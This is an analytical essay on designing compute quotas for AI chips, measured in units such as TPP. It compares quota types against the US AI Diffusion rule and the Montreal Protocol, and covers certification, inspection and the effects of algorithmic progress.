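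If an international schedule were based on a wrong forecast of chip progress, correcting it would require new negotiations, and some parties would benefit from leaving the error in place. Companies and countries with large orders could block a tighter quota if chips improved faster than expected, and would ask for a looser one if progress slowed. A schedule that is easy to change in response to such requests loses much of the predictability that justified it.

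A schedule for packaged chips also strengthens the incentive to make larger ones, because permits become scarcer every year.

### Reviews and bounds

Governments could reduce these risks by scheduling reviews from the start. They might set cuts for the first two years, measure how much chips had improved, and use a formula in the agreement to set the next two years' cuts. Officials would need a performance rating such as TPP, but only every second year.

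The formula has to make up for past forecasting errors as well as adjust future cuts. Suppose officials forecast that chips will improve by 36 percent a year, but they improve by 80 percent. After two years, compute is 75 percent above the target. Raising the yearly cut to 44 percent would stop further growth, but compute would stay 75 percent too high. To return to the target within a year, officials would have to cut the quota by 68 percent.

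Producers could hardly plan for cuts of that size, so governments might set upper and lower bounds. With bounds of 20 and 50 percent, for example, companies would know they would never lose more than half their quota in one year. The lower bound would limit what they could gain by lobbying for smaller cuts, but if progress slowed to 15 percent a year, it would make compute shrink by 8 percent a year.

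The upper bound slows corrections when they matter most. If chips improved by 80 percent a year and the quota could fall by at most 50 percent, compute would decline by only 10 percent a year, and removing the 75 percent excess would take more than five years. An upper bound of 60 percent would shorten this to less than two years, but companies would have to plan for losing 60 percent of their quota in a year.

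## Quotas that follow performance

Reviews every two years correct a forecast only after it has gone wrong. Governments can avoid forecasting by tying the quota to the measured performance of the chips on sale. They can set the quota directly in total processing performance (TPP), or keep it in chips or wafers and recalculate it each year.

### Direct and recalculated quotas

Under a direct quota, each chip sold uses up its own rating. If producers sell n₁ chips with a TPP of r₁, n₂ chips with a TPP of r₂, and so on, they have to satisfy

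n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … ≤ T

where T is the quota in TPP. A quota of 60 billion TPP allows one million B300s, about 429,000 Rubins, or any mix with the same total. When a new model appears, officials only have to rate it. The total stays at or below T however fast chips improve.

Under a recalculated quota, officials still announce a number of chips. They get it by dividing T by the average TPP of the chips sold the year before:

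N(t) = T / p(t − 1)

Producers fill this quota with the current year's chips, which are faster, so the admitted compute is

C(t) = T × p(t) / p(t − 1) = T × (1 + g)

If measurements lag by a year, compute therefore exceeds the target by one year's growth, which is 36 percent at the lowest rate for chips and 80 percent at the highest. The excess doesn't compound, because each recalculation starts from new measurements. The table compares the options, with the target set at 100.

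| Quota | 36% growth, year 1 | 36% growth, year 5 | 80% growth, year 1 | 80% growth, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of chips | 136 | 465 | 180 | 1,890 |
| Fixed schedule that assumes 36% | 100 | 100 | 132 | 406 |
| Recalculated from last year's chips | 136 | 136 | 180 | 180 |
| Recalculated, with 36% added for expected growth | 100 | 100 | 132 | 132 |
| Direct quota in TPP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

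The fourth row still uses a forecast, but only for one year at a time. Officials could also recalculate every quarter, which would reduce the excess to about 8 percent at the lower growth rate and 16 percent at the higher one. For a wafer quota, p is the TPP from one wafer, and a one-year lag would leave compute about 53 percent too high at the average rate since the A100.

Actual errors would vary from year to year because performance jumps when a new generation of chips arrives. If the US government had recalculated a quota for Nvidia each year based on the performance of the previous year's average chip, compute would have exceeded the target by 143 percent in 2023, 2 percent in 2024 and 116 percent in 2025.

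Within each year, a recalculated quota is still a unit cap, so producers would still want to fill it with their strongest chips. Doing so would shrink the next quota, but all producers would share the reduction. Suppose a company with a tenth of the market makes its chips 50 percent faster. It sells 50 percent more compute that year, but the world's average chip performance rises by only 5 percent, so everyone's next quota falls by just under 5 percent. A direct quota removes this incentive because a faster chip uses up more of the seller's own allowance.

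### The AI Diffusion quotas

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the US AI Diffusion rule, contained several direct quotas. One limited the chips installed in a country to a total of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s), so chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting. A country at its limit could have scrapped nine H100s to make room for one Rubin. Governments that gave the United States security assurances could have had their limit doubled.

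Two other allowances did not count towards the country limit. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty buyers using their full exemption could have imported more compute in one year than the country limit allowed in three. Companies that passed a security review could build much larger data centres, under an allocation that rose over time. The table shows part of the schedule for that allocation, which applied to each company in each country.

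| Period | Allocation, millions of TPP | As H100s | As Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,583 | 100,000 | 11,300 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 13,600 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 | 30,500 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 36,200 |

The bureau based these numbers on an analysis of the cluster size needed to train the biggest AI models and how fast such clusters would grow over three years. It set each allocation about 12 months, or one generation, behind the leading cluster to preserve a lead while letting compute grow. The allocations rise eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year, so a company 12 months behind would have roughly 35 percent of the leading cluster's compute.

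Officials fixed the allocations in advance, as a schedule in units of performance. Using these units meant they did not have to predict how fast each chip would improve, but they still had to forecast how large clusters would become. If the largest clusters had grown 2.5-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers, they would have grown only 6.3-fold in those two years, and foreign companies would have closed part of the gap. The bureau planned to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and set none beyond 2027.

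If the company limit had been a fixed count of 40,000 chips, it would have allowed 40,000 H100s at the start and 40,000 Rubins later. Those Rubins would have a combined TPP of 5.6 billion, more than the rule's final allocation. The next table compares the country limit with a hypothetical limit of 50,000 chips.

| If all chips are | Chips allowed by 790 million TPP | Compute of 50,000 chips, in H100-equivalents by TPP |
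|---|---|---|
| H100s | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| B200s | 19,800 | 127,000 |
| B300s | 13,200 | 190,000 |
| Rubins | 5,600 | 443,000 |

The two limits are the same for H100s and differ almost ninefold for Rubins. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the country limit as the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs and the doubled limit as "100,000 of today's advanced GPUs". Those counts apply only to GPUs of that time. By 2027, the doubled limit would have allowed only about 11,000 Rubins.

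A fixed amount of TPP also becomes a smaller share of the world total as other countries add hardware. Fifty thousand H100s were about 0.25 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the same chips would be less than 0.04 percent by the end of 2027. The rule treated the largest cloud companies from allied countries more generously, letting each place up to 7 percent of its total TPP in any one country outside that group. A company with two million H100-equivalents could therefore install 140,000 in a country whose own limit was 50,000, and its allowance would grow as its total TPP grew.

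### Why the US government withdrew the rule

Most objections were about which countries faced a quota. Hmaidi and Chang, of the German think tank MERICS, reported in *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress* that the rule caused bad feeling in many European capitals because it exempted 10 EU members and put quotas on the other 17. A cloud provider serving Austria might have moved its data centres to Germany to avoid the quota, which would have strained the EU's single market. Hmaidi and Chang thought the quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run. The limits for the roughly 120 affected countries added up to about six million H100s.

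But the limit was much too low for a few countries. The preliminary agreement with the United Arab Emirates covered 500,000 chips a year. If those were B300s, one year's imports would be 38 times the country limit, although companies with their own allocations could have imported some of them outside that limit.

Nvidia was the most prominent company to oppose the rule, according to Kharon, a firm that analyses trade and security risks. The Commerce Department announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not criticise TPP, and all three complaints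 would have applied equally to a limit on the number of chips.

The bureau has also continued to use the metric. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule, noting that nobody had ever enforced it, and introduced the new controls on renting chips to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the controls apply to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or 85 Rubins, so one rack of 72 Rubins stays below the threshold and two exceed it. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings.

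The metric therefore seems to have had little to do with the withdrawal. But the quotas never took effect, so they don't show how producers or buyers would respond to a limit measured in TPP.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, is a better test of a weighted quota. Governments multiply the tonnes of each gas by its ozone depletion potential, which is its damage per tonne relative to the gas CFC-11, and keep the total for each group of gases below a limit. A limit of 100 weighted tonnes allows 100 tonnes of CFC-11, or 125 tonnes of CFC-113, whose weight is 0.8. A direct TPP quota uses the same calculation, with chips in place of tonnes and TPP in place of ozone damage per tonne.

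The treaty combined these weights with fixed cuts. For the main CFCs, developed countries agreed to freeze the weighted total at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. Governments agreed to reassess the controls at least every four years, and they could tighten the schedule for gases already covered without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they decided to end production of these CFCs almost completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. A United Nations-backed assessment published in 2023 found that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned ozone-depleting substances.

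Governments could apply the same method to chips. If they start with a quota of T₀ and cut it by a fraction c each year, then

T(t) = T₀ × (1 − c)^t

If c is 20 percent, new compute falls by 20 percent a year however fast hardware improves. To get the same result from a quota on the number of chips, officials would have to cut the quota by 41 percent a year if chip performance improved by 36 percent a year, and by 56 percent if it improved by 80 percent. A schedule set in TPP only has to include the reduction that governments want, because the chip ratings already account for improvements in hardware.

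Weights were easier to maintain for gases than they would be for chips, because a molecule of CFC-11 stays equally harmful from year to year, while every new chip model needs a rating. The treaty also aimed to end production of most of the gases, so small errors in the weights mattered less as output approached zero. Under a quota meant to hold compute steady for decades, such errors would continue to matter.

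### Who certifies a chip's performance

Under the AI Diffusion rule, licence applicants would have calculated TPP themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security required the total for every item on an application, along with a purchase order, and encouraged applicants to explain their figures. For the yearly exemption, buyers would have certified their own totals. The bureau's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the text of that exemption, required a buyer to declare that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP that year from all its suppliers combined. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a company couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Exporters had 30 days after shipment to submit the declaration, so if a buyer lied to several exporters, the chips could have arrived before officials added up the total.

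Self-certification is riskier under a production quota, because a low rating lets a company sell more chips. The B300 has one rating when it runs alone and another when it runs in Nvidia's rack, and the two differ by 11 percent. Under a limit of 790 million TPP, the lower rating would allow 14,600 chips and the higher one 13,200. Manufacturers usually advertise the highest speed they can, which discourages a false low rating, but they could publish a low figure and privately tell large customers how to exceed it.

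An independent laboratory, like those that test chips under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, could measure a chip's clock speed, count its active circuits and test whether a buyer could turn on any disabled ones. If a buyer could, officials would rate the chip as though all its circuits were active. For an H20, that would raise the TPP from 2,368 to about 15,800.

Officials also have to know how many chips each producer made. They can set the legal limit in TPP and count wafers as a check. Suppose a producer reports one billion TPP of Rubins, which is about 7,140 chips. At 21 working chips per wafer, it would need 340 wafers. If yields were as high as 85 percent, the same wafers could have produced about 8,670 chips, so the report could omit up to 210 million TPP. Counting chips at the packaging plant would reduce this uncertainty. *How to Catch a GPU* describes production monitoring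 as feasible because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging for AI chips and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory.

Inspectors could then check that the chips reached their declared owners. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could start physical inspections immediately if they had access to data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removed any. For a TPP quota, they would also record each chip's model, since a room of Rubins may look much like a room of B300s.

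### Unmeasured qualities and the reward for better chips

Producers can respond to any index by improving what it leaves out. The Montreal Protocol had this problem too. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which have an ozone weight of zero but are strong greenhouse gases. The treaty did not limit HFCs until governments adopted an amendment in 2016, which added separate weights for their effect on the climate and set a new schedule of cuts.

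A chip quota based on TPP would most obviously miss memory and the links between chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this, because its limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to computing capacity or memory, whichever a cluster exceeds first. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An owner could therefore keep 16 H200s outside a monitored facility if only TPP counted, but the memory limit reduces that to nine. Rubins reach the computing limit first, because their computing capacity has grown faster than their memory, and an owner could keep only one.

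A worldwide quota could use two totals in the same way, one for TPP and one for memory bandwidth. Al Ramiah and colleagues already suggest using compute density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results to decide which chips count as high-performance. They propose that national authorities allocate quotas to manufacturers. The same measurements could determine how much of a quota each chip uses. Two totals would leave fewer gaps than one, but would give producers and governments more to negotiate over.

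A direct quota also weakens the reward for making faster chips. Suppose the right to sell one TPP costs $1. The seller of an H100 then needs permits worth $15,800 and the seller of a Rubin needs $140,000, whereas under a unit cap each would need one permit. Under the direct quota, a producer gains from a faster chip only if the chip lowers other costs, for example by needing fewer packages, less wiring or less electricity for the same arithmetic.

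Companies would still gain from those savings, but less than in a growing market. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a design that saves ten cents per TPP would apply to about six times as much output two years later. Under a constant quota, it would apply to the same output every year, so companies would have less reason to spend billions on new designs and factories. Governments that adopted the cap to slow AI may welcome slower hardware progress, since it would also limit how quickly compute could grow if the agreement collapsed. But scientists and other users would pay more for computing.

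### Constant compute and better algorithms

A direct quota can hold hardware compute constant but not AI capability, because algorithms keep improving. According to Rhodium Group, confidence in compute controls fell within a week of the AI Diffusion rule's publication, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

Algorithms are improving much faster than chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

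Analysts often multiply hardware compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". With total hardware compute growing 3.3-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows about 20-fold. If governments held total hardware compute constant, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year. Most of this large reduction would come from stopping growth in the number of chips. Fixing only the number of chips would leave effective compute growing about 8-fold a year if chip performance improved by 36 percent a year, and 11-fold if it improved by 80 percent. Indexing the quota to chip performance would lower both rates to sixfold.

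It is uncertain how much a cap would slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined a catalogue of past innovations and calculated what share developers could have made under various compute limits, such as 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would allow five H100s or 16 A100s. It concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. They could both be right if a single innovation needs little hardware but a company with more hardware can test many more ideas. In that case a tight cap would reduce the sixfold rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

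Algorithmic progress also makes violations easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 H100s today and algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same run would need about 17,000 after one year and 2,800 after two.

Governments could cut the quota faster than hardware improves, much as the Montreal Protocol cut its limits on gases whose ozone-depletion weights never changed. But a quota on new chips can't shrink fast enough to offset a sixfold yearly gain. Holding effective compute constant would require the hardware in use to fall by 83 percent a year, and most existing chips will run for several more years even if production stops.

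Suppose chips last five years and output has been steady long enough for the stock to level off. If governments then halved the TPP quota every year, the stock would fall to 19 percent of its original size after five years. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, they would improve almost 7,800-fold over the same period, and effective compute would grow about 1,500-fold. The cuts would hold effective compute to its starting level only if algorithmic progress slowed to about 39 percent a year. If progress stayed close to its present rate, governments would also have to switch off chips already in use or restrict what developers do with them.
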